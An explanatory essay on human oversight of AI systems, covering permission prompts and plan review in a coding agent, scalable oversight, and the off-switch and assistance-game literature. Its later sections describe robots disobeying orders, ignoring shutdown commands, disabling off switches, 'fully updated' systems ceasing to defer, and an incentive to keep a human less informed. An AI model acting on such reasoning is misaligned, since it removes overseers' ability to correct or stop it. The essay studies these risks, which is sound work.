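# Human oversight as a source of information for AI systems, and how to keep it from becoming a bottleneck

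## What does human oversight contribute, and when does it become a bottleneck?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people observe, judge, correct or approve what the system does, during training or after deployment. Most discussion treats oversight as a safeguard, in which a person can stop the system when something goes wrong. People can also give the system information that improves its work, such as what the user really wanted or which claims are false. Both uses of oversight take people's time, and AI systems produce output much faster than people can read it.

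Human oversight plays both roles in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal that someone has set.) Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the older default, in which the agent waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. The agent can also present a plan for a piece of work and wait for the user to approve or reject it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans.

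The two figures are hard to compare, because most individual commands are harmless and should be approved. A controlled test provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands. The data come from Anthropic and concern its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't protecting their own code. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

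A permission prompt only lets the person stop the agent. The person answers yes or no, and after a yes the agent does exactly what it would have done anyway. A user who rejects a plan can also explain what is wrong with it, and the agent can write a different one.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines this difference formally. It models a process shared between human and machine as a computation that at certain points sends a question to a person and continues with the answer. The question is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of halting with no output. A process with no real query is called trivial monitoring, because the person can stop the machine but has no other influence on the result. In the paper's example, a route planner that shows the driver one route to accept or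 reject leaves the driver with trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice determines the outcome, and if driver and planner work out the destination, timing and stops together, the driver contributes information throughout. The form of the question also affects how much work the person has to do. Twenty yes-or-no questions can carry as much information as one choice from a list of about a million options, but a person could not get through a list that long.

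By this test, most permission prompts are close to trivial monitoring. A refusal that makes the agent look for another approach gives it some information, but only about what not to do.

The more familiar terms describe the person's position relative to the system. A human *in the loop* takes an active part while the system runs. A human *on the loop* supervises and steps in only when necessary, and with the human *out of the loop* the system operates without direct intervention. Being in the loop does not guarantee influence over what the system does. A user who has to click "approve" before every command is in the loop in the ordinary sense, but may do nothing more than slow or stop the system. Chiodo and colleagues apply these terms to systems in use and do not cover training, where much human information enters.

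### Where human input enters

People can contribute their judgement at the start by writing down goals and rules. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, an AI model criticises and revises answers according to a written list of principles, and its verdicts then serve as training feedback in place of human ratings. The list takes as long to write for a thousand answers as for a billion, but its writers cannot judge cases they did not foresee. Users write rules too, which save time because nobody reviews each case any more. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up a standing permission for some kind of command, and that many of these permissions were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

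People next contribute by rating answers during training. A language model that has learned to continue text does not yet give the answers its developers want, and for most tasks no algorithm can check whether an answer is helpful. Developers could pay people to write example answers, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that it is easier and cheaper to have people judge answers the model has produced. Comparing answers also provides information about their relative quality that a written example lacks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at alternative answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how people would rate an answer, including answers that no person has read. The language model then produces more answers,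 the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to be present for this last stage, because the reward model's predictions replace the raters' judgments.

Careful rating is still slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check single sentences from AI answers for factual accuracy. Raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so checking 1,918 sentences several times each took close to 800 hours. In later rounds, some of which used sentences the AI model was unsure about or gave raters extra material to read, the rate was 13 to 15 an hour.

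To test a finished model, crowd workers score its outputs, specialists probe it in their own fields, and researchers write prompts meant to get around its safety training. These people supply the standard of comparison. In their study, Jain and colleagues treated the verdicts of especially careful raters as the correct answers and scored both the AI model and everyone else against them. A test can work with a sample, so the hours of human work need not grow with the number of users, but each judgement has to be good. Jain and colleagues expect such reference verdicts to become harder to collect as models improve.

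Approving an action as it happens takes only seconds, but the user has to be there whenever the agent stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. In return, the user judges the specific action in its setting before any harm is done, which no other kind of oversight can offer.

When people review work afterwards, the AI doesn't have to wait for them. In a customer's account in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and three proposed code changes were ready in the morning. The reviewer can choose when to read and how much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) goes further and proposes examining only selected pieces of work. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible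 for a piece to explain it without AI help. If they could not, development of that piece would stop until they could. However, late review gives errors time to spread. A flaw in AI research code may already have affected a trained model, and removing it can mean training the model again.

### Too little time and too little ability

Oversight can fail at any of these points because there is more AI output than people have time to judge. This is the volume limit. AI writes at least three quarters of new code at Anthropic, and Bodkin and colleagues quote the company's forecast that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff cannot review code as fast as the AI model generates it. This could happen even if the reviewers were able to understand every line.

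The difficulty limit is the point at which people cannot tell good output from bad, however much time they have. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a single move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows two limits on human oversight, knowledge and time. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Another half-hour would have solved the problem with the stories but done little for the exam. The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing far too well without help (84% against 57% for the others on the exam, and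 89% against 49% on the stories). Both limits therefore depend on who is judging as well as on the task.

In that experiment, chatting with an imperfect AI assistant raised scores on both tasks. Other remedies address one limit but not the other. A reward model helps with volume by using a few ratings to score many answers, but it learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. Reward models are known to favour long answers, and Shah and colleagues suggest that tired or unmotivated raters who treat length as a sign of quality may be part of the cause. Hiring more raters with the same habit would only strengthen the reward model's bias towards length.

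A method meant to make oversight easier can also take more of people's limited time. In *debate*, two copies of an AI model argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who then needs to assess only the arguments. When Jain and colleagues tested a simple one-round debate, raters had twice as much text to read as with the next longest kind of assistance, and they were no more accurate than raters without help. The AI model had no training in arguing both sides, so this is weak evidence against debate in general, but it does show that the extra time goes into reading.

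Some help serves both purposes. Shah and colleagues imagine a legal contract of several thousand pages, which an expert lawyer could check but only over a very long time, so a single document is enough to reach the volume limit. If a second AI model points to a few lines that contain a suspected flaw, the lawyer can judge them quickly. This works only if the flaw is visible in a few lines.

A company can't always tell whether its reviewers miss dangerous commands because they lack skill or because they see too many prompts. In Anthropic's test with the planted command, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, although the later commands were no harder to recognise. A company that saw only the 5% might conclude that its reviewers lacked skill and give them more training, when they needed fewer prompts.

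### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI systems well when human time or ability falls short. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem as a shortage of time rather than ability, in which a designer can judge the result but can't do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot, which would ideally aim at how happy the user would be after inspecting the work for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. These signs can mislead, since the robot could hide a mess under the rug. The robot should also treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. The paper proposes training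 in which the system sees its true score on a small fraction of occasions, which it might choose itself, and learns which of the quicker signs predict that score and when.

The later meaning drops that assumption. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) shows the change in a single passage. It starts from designers' limited resources, then argues that with sufficiently general AI the issue is no longer data efficiency or human effort, because people will be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. A year later, Bowman and colleagues used the term for supervising AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task requires. They cite the 2016 paper for the idea, and Dario Amodei is an author of both papers, so nobody seems to have regarded this as a break. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation and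 the complexity of what people have to evaluate as two sources of the same problem.

Google DeepMind's researchers call scalable oversight *amplified oversight* because, as Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote, "scalable" may also refer to spreading oversight across a large number of inputs. Shah and colleagues define the aim as feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. This definition sets a standard for the quality of a judgement but leaves open how many such judgements people can provide. Usage still varies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats "amplified" and "scalable" as synonyms, while *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses "scalable" for the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise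 a stronger system.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and that attention has gone to the wrong limit, or at least the later one. They know of no work on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. The 2016 paper did address scarce human time, but for providing training signals, not for reading what an agent has built. Bodkin and colleagues' evidence that volume will become a problem first is suggestive at best. Part of it consists of remarks by staff at AI companies, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam also wrote that researchers are losing both "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models, which sounds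 as if they are reaching both limits at the same time.

### Will people remain useful?

Jain and colleagues expect human input to stay necessary, and they don't say when that might end. They argue that AI ability is uneven, so people may keep an advantage on particular cases even where AI is better on average. They also regard people as the authority on human values, which keep changing. And they would not trust a capable AI rater without some outside check, since it might sabotage the ratings. They do expect people's work to change, since developers might hand all routine rating to AI models and still need people to write the rules for those models and evaluate their ratings. Yet they also call it "the default trajectory" that AI alone consistently outperforms teams of humans and AI, in which case they see little reason to keep people in most decisions.

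Others expect the human share to shrink towards zero. The classifier that outdid Anthropic's testers supports this view, at least for the approval of single commands. A more radical argument holds that an AI system could learn to predict the judgements of a panel of human reviewers, and that the panel need not meet once the predictions are accurate. But checking their accuracy, and checking it again when opinions shift, requires fresh judgements from real people, though far fewer than deciding every case would. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how small the sample can become and whether the people in it will still understand what they are judging. People still supply the intent even in the last stage of AI adoption described by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In that stage, the AI model starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

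## When is it worth an AI system's while to ask a human?

Asking a person a question takes their time and delays the work, so an AI system should ask only when the answer is likely to improve what it does next. Decision theory measures this improvement as the *value of information*, which is the expected result with the information minus the expected result without it. An answer that could not change the decision has no value. Apart from the delay and the person's time, an answer never has negative value to a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it.

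Suppose an AI assistant could move a traveller to an earlier flight but doesn't know whether she has a reason to prefer the later one. With probability 0.8 she would be glad of the change and it would be worth +10 to her, and with probability 0.2 she would miss something important and it would be worth −30. Rebooking without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks, and she answers correctly and without any inconvenience, it rebooks only in the good case, and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Her answer is worth 8 − 2 = 6, the expected loss it prevents (0.2 × 30).

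### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses the same choice to find out whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The action is worth U to the human, and a robot that is off is worth 0. The robot receives the same payoff as the human, but only the human knows U.

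A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0). For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and so the same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the expected value. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, even if it is almost certain which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

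The result depends on the human's choice being connected with U. If chance rather than a person decided whether the robot stopped, and let the action through with probability q, waiting would yield q × E[U]. That lies between 0 and E[U], so the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself. In the flight example, tossing a coin instead of asking the traveller would reduce the expected value from 2 to 1.

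The off switch only lets a human stop the robot, but in this model the robot doesn't disable it because the human's choice to use it or not provides useful information. Chiodo and colleagues would still class this as trivial monitoring, even though the traveller's yes or no was worth 6 in the example.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple case of what researchers now call an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had defined these games a few months earlier. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in a shared world over a series of steps. After each step, both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both of their actions and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible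 values and updates it as it watches the human act. The robot always aims to increase the human's reward, and learning about θ makes it better at this. For example, if the robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than come to want coffee itself.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human can make two items, after which the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this and had no other clue to the strength of her preference would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands what she is signaling makes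 50 of each, worth 50. She would have taught the robot less by doing her own part of the task as well as possible. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the human's move before making its own, and her best move depends on what the robot already believes as well as on what she wants.

### Wrong answers and costly questions

So far the human has been infallible and her time free. Let the traveller answer wrongly with probability e, whichever answer is right, and let each question cost c in the same units as U. A wrong answer now blocks some good changes and lets through some bad ones:

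value of asking first = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e − c = 8 − 14e − c.

Acting without asking still yields 2, so asking is better only if 14e + c is less than 6, where e is the chance that she is wrong and c is the value lost by asking. If c is 0, she must be wrong in fewer than about 43% of cases (6/14). If c is 3, she must be wrong in fewer than about 21% (3/14). If c is 6, asking isn't worthwhile even if she is never wrong.

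Suppose the assistant becomes surer that the traveller wants the change, for instance because it has seen more of her past trips. At a probability of 0.99, acting without asking yields 9.9 − 0.3 = 9.6, and a perfect answer that took no effort to get would raise this only to 9.9. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking yields 9.9 − 10.2e. Even if asking takes no effort, it is now better than acting without asking only if she is wrong in fewer than about 3% of cases.

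| Probability that she wants the change | Best result without asking | Result with a free, correct answer | Value of that answer | Error rate above which a free question no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (do nothing) | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0 (either) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 2 (rebook) | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 6 (rebook) | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 (rebook) | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |

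The value of asking is highest at 0.75, where acting and doing nothing are equally good, and it falls as the assistant becomes more certain in either direction. The traveller's ability is the same in the second row and the last, but her 10% error rate, which is acceptable at 0.8, makes her answers harmful at 0.99.

A single error rate is a simplification, since people may miss harmful actions much more often than they block good ones. If the traveller caught bad changes only as often as Anthropic's testers refused the planted command (13.6%), and never blocked a good one, her answers would be worth 0.136 × 6, or about 0.8. Asking her would not be worthwhile if the burden of the question exceeded that value.

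Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that she allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, the traveller would approve a good change 73% of the time and a disastrous one only 5% of the time. If the assistant is 80% sure the change is good, asking would yield about 5.6, compared with 2 from acting. If it is 99% sure, asking would yield about 7.2, less than the 9.6 from acting, because she would turn down more than a quarter of the good changes.

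For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a general formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of acting and switching off:

Δ = σ² × (how strongly approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's overrides aren't random, and it approaches zero as σ² does. The second is what the robot would lose if they were random. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the toddler shouldn't have an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first signals her preferences and the robot estimates them by machine learning. If she is only partly rational,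 the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper concludes that developers should avoid models that give a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

Designers should make a system only as unsure as the evidence warrants. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer building a robot for customers with varying tastes, the robot created the most value at that level of uncertainty. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain and knows the human to be irrational has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

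### Overruling a mistaken order

If people make mistakes, a system that understands what they want might do better by sometimes disobeying them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. A robot that estimates the human's preferences from all her past orders can do better, because it can spot an occasional mistaken order that doesn't fit the others. For example, if a traveller who has turned down every dawn flight for years orders one for 5 a.m., she may have mistyped.

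The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it moves towards obeying only the orders that are best for her. The less reliable she is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it takes longer to learn from her noisier orders. The robot in the model can't ask about a strange order before deciding whether to follow it, which would be the obvious remedy for the 5 a.m. flight. So the paper shows that blind obedience can leave the human worse off, but it doesn't show that disobeying is better than asking her first.

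All this assumes that the robot knows what people can care about. In the paper's simulations, a human's preferences depend on ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of them disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. If the travel assistant's model covers price and journey time but not an evening with family, the assistant will treat the traveller's reasons as noise. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features made the safer mistake of obeying more than necessary, and it still ended up with the full advantage of autonomy.

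Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, here ten orders, and checks how often it would have chosen the same action using its own model if each order had been the first it received. If the model is suitable, the robot's choices should match nearly all of the orders. If they don't, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this protected robots that lacked features and did no lasting harm to the performance of those that had them all.

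### A system that is wrong about what it is uncertain about

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug, with Milli and colleagues on one side and Ryan Carey on the other. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that people need an off switch most when something in the system has gone wrong, and that the same fault may remove the system's reason to respect the switch. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.)

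In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The human's orders can teach the faulty robot about θ, but it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so they give it no reason to stop. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which makes for an average loss of 2.5, more than the human can gain in the rest of the game. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot ignores it.

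Carey then lets the designers hard-wire the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown in case the robot has disobeyed, which gives an expected value of 0.9. The gain disappears if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the button. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module whose code people can verify and which works even when the rest of the system has large errors.

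The sign error is a crude fault, but Carey notes that a wrong prior (the probabilities a system starts from) can do the same damage. In the flight example, suppose the true probability that the traveller wants the change is 0.8, the assistant believes it is 0.99, and she gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 9.6 and asking 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 and asking 6.6. Each decision not to ask therefore loses 4.6, and the assistant cannot detect the loss from its own figures. Whether a system asks when it should depends on its *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

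The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would catch some of these faults but miss one that Carey describes. If a robot's model doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one, the robot will seem to predict the human perfectly as long as she keeps choosing the good one. After the trial, it may carry out the bad one every time.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accept the criticism but point out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. (*Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.) They add that, as far as they know, the creators of assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem for a system with a faulty model. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't much help anyone who has to rely on it, because a designer usually can't tell in advance whether the model is sound.

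### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even if the programmers make no mistakes in the code. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which produced much of the work on assistance games.

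An AI system that is uncertain about a human's preferences defers to her because she has information about them that it lacks. If her behaviour reveals those preferences, the system can learn them by watching her and then act on them itself. A system that is better than people at getting things done will expect better results from learning and then acting than from letting them switch it off. Even before it finishes learning, it has a reason to avoid being shut down if it can predict that it will eventually have no more use for human answers. Once it has learned all it can, it is *fully updated* and behaves like a system with a fixed goal.

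If the assistant can read the traveller's email and learn from it whether she wants the change, with an error rate of 5%, relying on the email yields 8 − 14 × 0.05 = 7.3. Asking her yields 6.6 if she errs 10% of the time. After reading a message that favours the change, the assistant is about 98.7% sure, and asking her would be worthwhile only if she erred in fewer than 4% of cases, even if the question took her no time or effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation that the human's use of the off switch is the only source of information in their game. They note that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

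If the assistant has learned the traveller's preferences correctly, she loses little when it stops asking. Some defenders of assistance games make a similar argument, and don't consider it a failure when a system declines a shutdown order that goes against what the person really wants. The danger is a system that has finished learning but is wrong about what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and which is unsure only about the colour. It could treat any protest as evidence about which colour people prefer.

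It is also hard to block the argument by making the system believe that watching people will teach it nothing. If the system believed that human behaviour revealed nothing about human preferences, it would learn nothing from a human's decision to press the off switch and would have no reason to respect it.

Russell and his co-authors address the danger of confident error by keeping the system's uncertainty about human preferences wide. A system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never come to accept a possibility it initially gave zero probability. In the usual illustration of full updating, for example, the AI considers three possible sets of values, and the human's real values are not among them. Milli, Russell and their colleagues conclude that including too many features of human preference is far better than including too few. If the range is wide enough to contain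 the truth, the system's estimates converge on it, and until they do, the system errs towards obedience.

Critics respond that designing a range of possibilities that is sure to lead to the right values may be as hard as writing down those values, and that people wanted a working off switch because they doubted they could do either. Carey adds that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and preferences is far beyond any computer, so designers will have to use approximations, which introduce their own errors.

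Computation has become less of an obstacle. Earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten or fewer possible settings of the human's preferences, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. A set that large can still leave out what a particular person cares about, so the result supports Russell's reply on feasibility but does not refute the critics' main point.

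A system would run out of reasons to ask sooner if it could learn about people in other ways. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* suggests that machines could build a general picture of human preferences from books, including novels, where readers see characters make choices and sometimes learn their motives. This would give a system a better starting point, but it would also bring full updating closer. However, assistance games treat θ as fixed, while Jain and colleagues expect human values to keep changing. If they do, old evidence goes out of date and some uncertainty always remains. The model then supports asking occasional fresh questions, but doesn't guarantee that a confident system will notice when they are due.

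### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down when a vigilant human would ask for it. Two of these are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. In most real work, though, the person and the system each have access to information the other doesn't.

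*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, again assuming that the human is rational and that asking carries no penalty. In its main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

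| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, without saying which kind it is, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since little can go wrong there, and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

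The result in this example depends on how little the assistant and the user can tell each other. If the assistant could add a single word about which kind of code it has, the user would approve only the two good combinations, and the value would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The value would be the same if she told the assistant her version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a side that knows, or can be told, everything relevant that the other knows can decide alone without loss. So an AI system that can fully explain its situation can always defer to a rational human, and it never needs to ask for approval if the human can fully explain hers. A poorly informed answer to a bare question may therefore reflect missing context rather than poor judgment. The section on routing cases covers what a reviewer should see.

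Between these extremes, a small improvement in what the human knows can make the assistant consult her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first knows only whether hers is 1-something or 2.0, and the assistant does best to ask every time, for a value of 1. When she knows the exact version, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking, and the value rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send slightly more informative messages can also reduce how often it defers. These examples were built to show that such cases can occur, not to measure how common they are.

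One finding in the paper is more worrying for human oversight. It concerns people who take a question at face value and draw no conclusion from the fact that the system asked it. Giving such a person more information can lower the joint result, because she may respond to it in a way that fits badly with what the system knows. A system that maximises the joint result could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

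### Many decisions and many systems

An assistant usually works for someone over months, which changes the value of a single answer. Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. In the first round, the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to ignore the order and propose the other action. The problem largely goes away if the human has a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the robot's work. She can then keep "shut down" for when she wants the robot to stop working, so her answers are more informative and shutdown is more reliable.

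Long tasks also make her answers less reliable. A person approving a plan with many steps and contingencies will make more mistakes than one approving a single step. Asking about each small step keeps the answers accurate, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks for permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, and judge it practically useless. If the system is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, with the payoffs of the flight example, perfect answers would add at most 100 × 0.3 = 30. With each question subtracting 1, asking every time would subtract 100, so the volume limit applies even when the person is never wrong.

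Some researchers prefer a system that asks only when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, accepting that it will sometimes act without giving anyone a chance to stop it. In their examples, the systems that fail the strict test mostly pause, gather more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and rarely go ahead with the action the human has just rejected. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a handful of small games in which the system has a correct model of the human.

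Repeated interaction also gives the human and the assistant time to learn how to communicate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives each of them a learning procedure and measures their joint earnings against a benchmark of about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. Over T rounds, their total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If they agree at the start on a code that links the human's actions to what the assistant should do, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 with the code and 1,000 without it.

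Asking a human has an added drawback when several AI systems work side by side. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether systems that would each defer to people on their own still do so together. If each system expects that another may act without consulting anyone, it risks losing to a faster rival while it waits for an answer. In the flight example, competition raises c, and once c exceeds 6, the assistant stops asking even a traveller who is never wrong.

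### Deferring without a reason to ask

Some researchers don't want deference to depend on the value of the answer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact on the rest of the world, and doing the task. No gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. The paper proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. It also proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation in longer tasks, even if the agent has learned each goal with some error.

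This meets part of Carey's demand, because the agent would no longer override people's instructions just because it had misjudged what they want. The agent must still have learned what counts as deference, and the guarantee is only as good as the limit on errors in what it learned. Deferring also lowers the average result when the system's confidence is justified. If the assistant is rightly 99% sure and the traveller errs 10% of the time, deferring to her yields 8.9 on average instead of 9.6. Accepting that loss of 0.7 keeps her able to stop an assistant whose confidence turns out to be wrong.

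## What do people know that a capable AI system does not?

In the flight example, asking was worthwhile because the traveller knew whether she wanted the change and the assistant didn't. People can know more than a capable AI system for three reasons. They may have seen or heard something that isn't in its data. They may use the same data but make different mistakes. Or the question may be about what they want.

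Researchers have known since at least 1954 that simple statistical rules often predict better than experts, but an expert can predict worse than a rule and still know something the rule leaves out. Comparing accuracy therefore doesn't show whether people know something a system does not. Suppose a patient's risk depends equally on a blood test and on how ill the patient looks. An algorithm that has only the blood test uses its exact value. A doctor considers both but rates each only as "good" or "bad", and her judgement varies from day to day. She may well make more errors than the algorithm, although only she takes the patient's appearance into account.

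### Observations missing from the data

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this kind of knowledge. The test checks whether an expert's judgement still predicts the outcome among cases that are identical in the data available to the algorithm. If X is that data, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction, the null hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X.

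The researchers pair up cases with the same recorded data and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two expert judgements. If the experts used only the recorded data, the swaps should leave the number of errors about the same. The researchers repeat this a thousand times. If almost none of the shuffled versions has as few errors as the real data, the experts must have used something else. An algorithm that uses only the recorded data must treat both cases in a pair alike, so the result applies to every such algorithm, however sophisticated.

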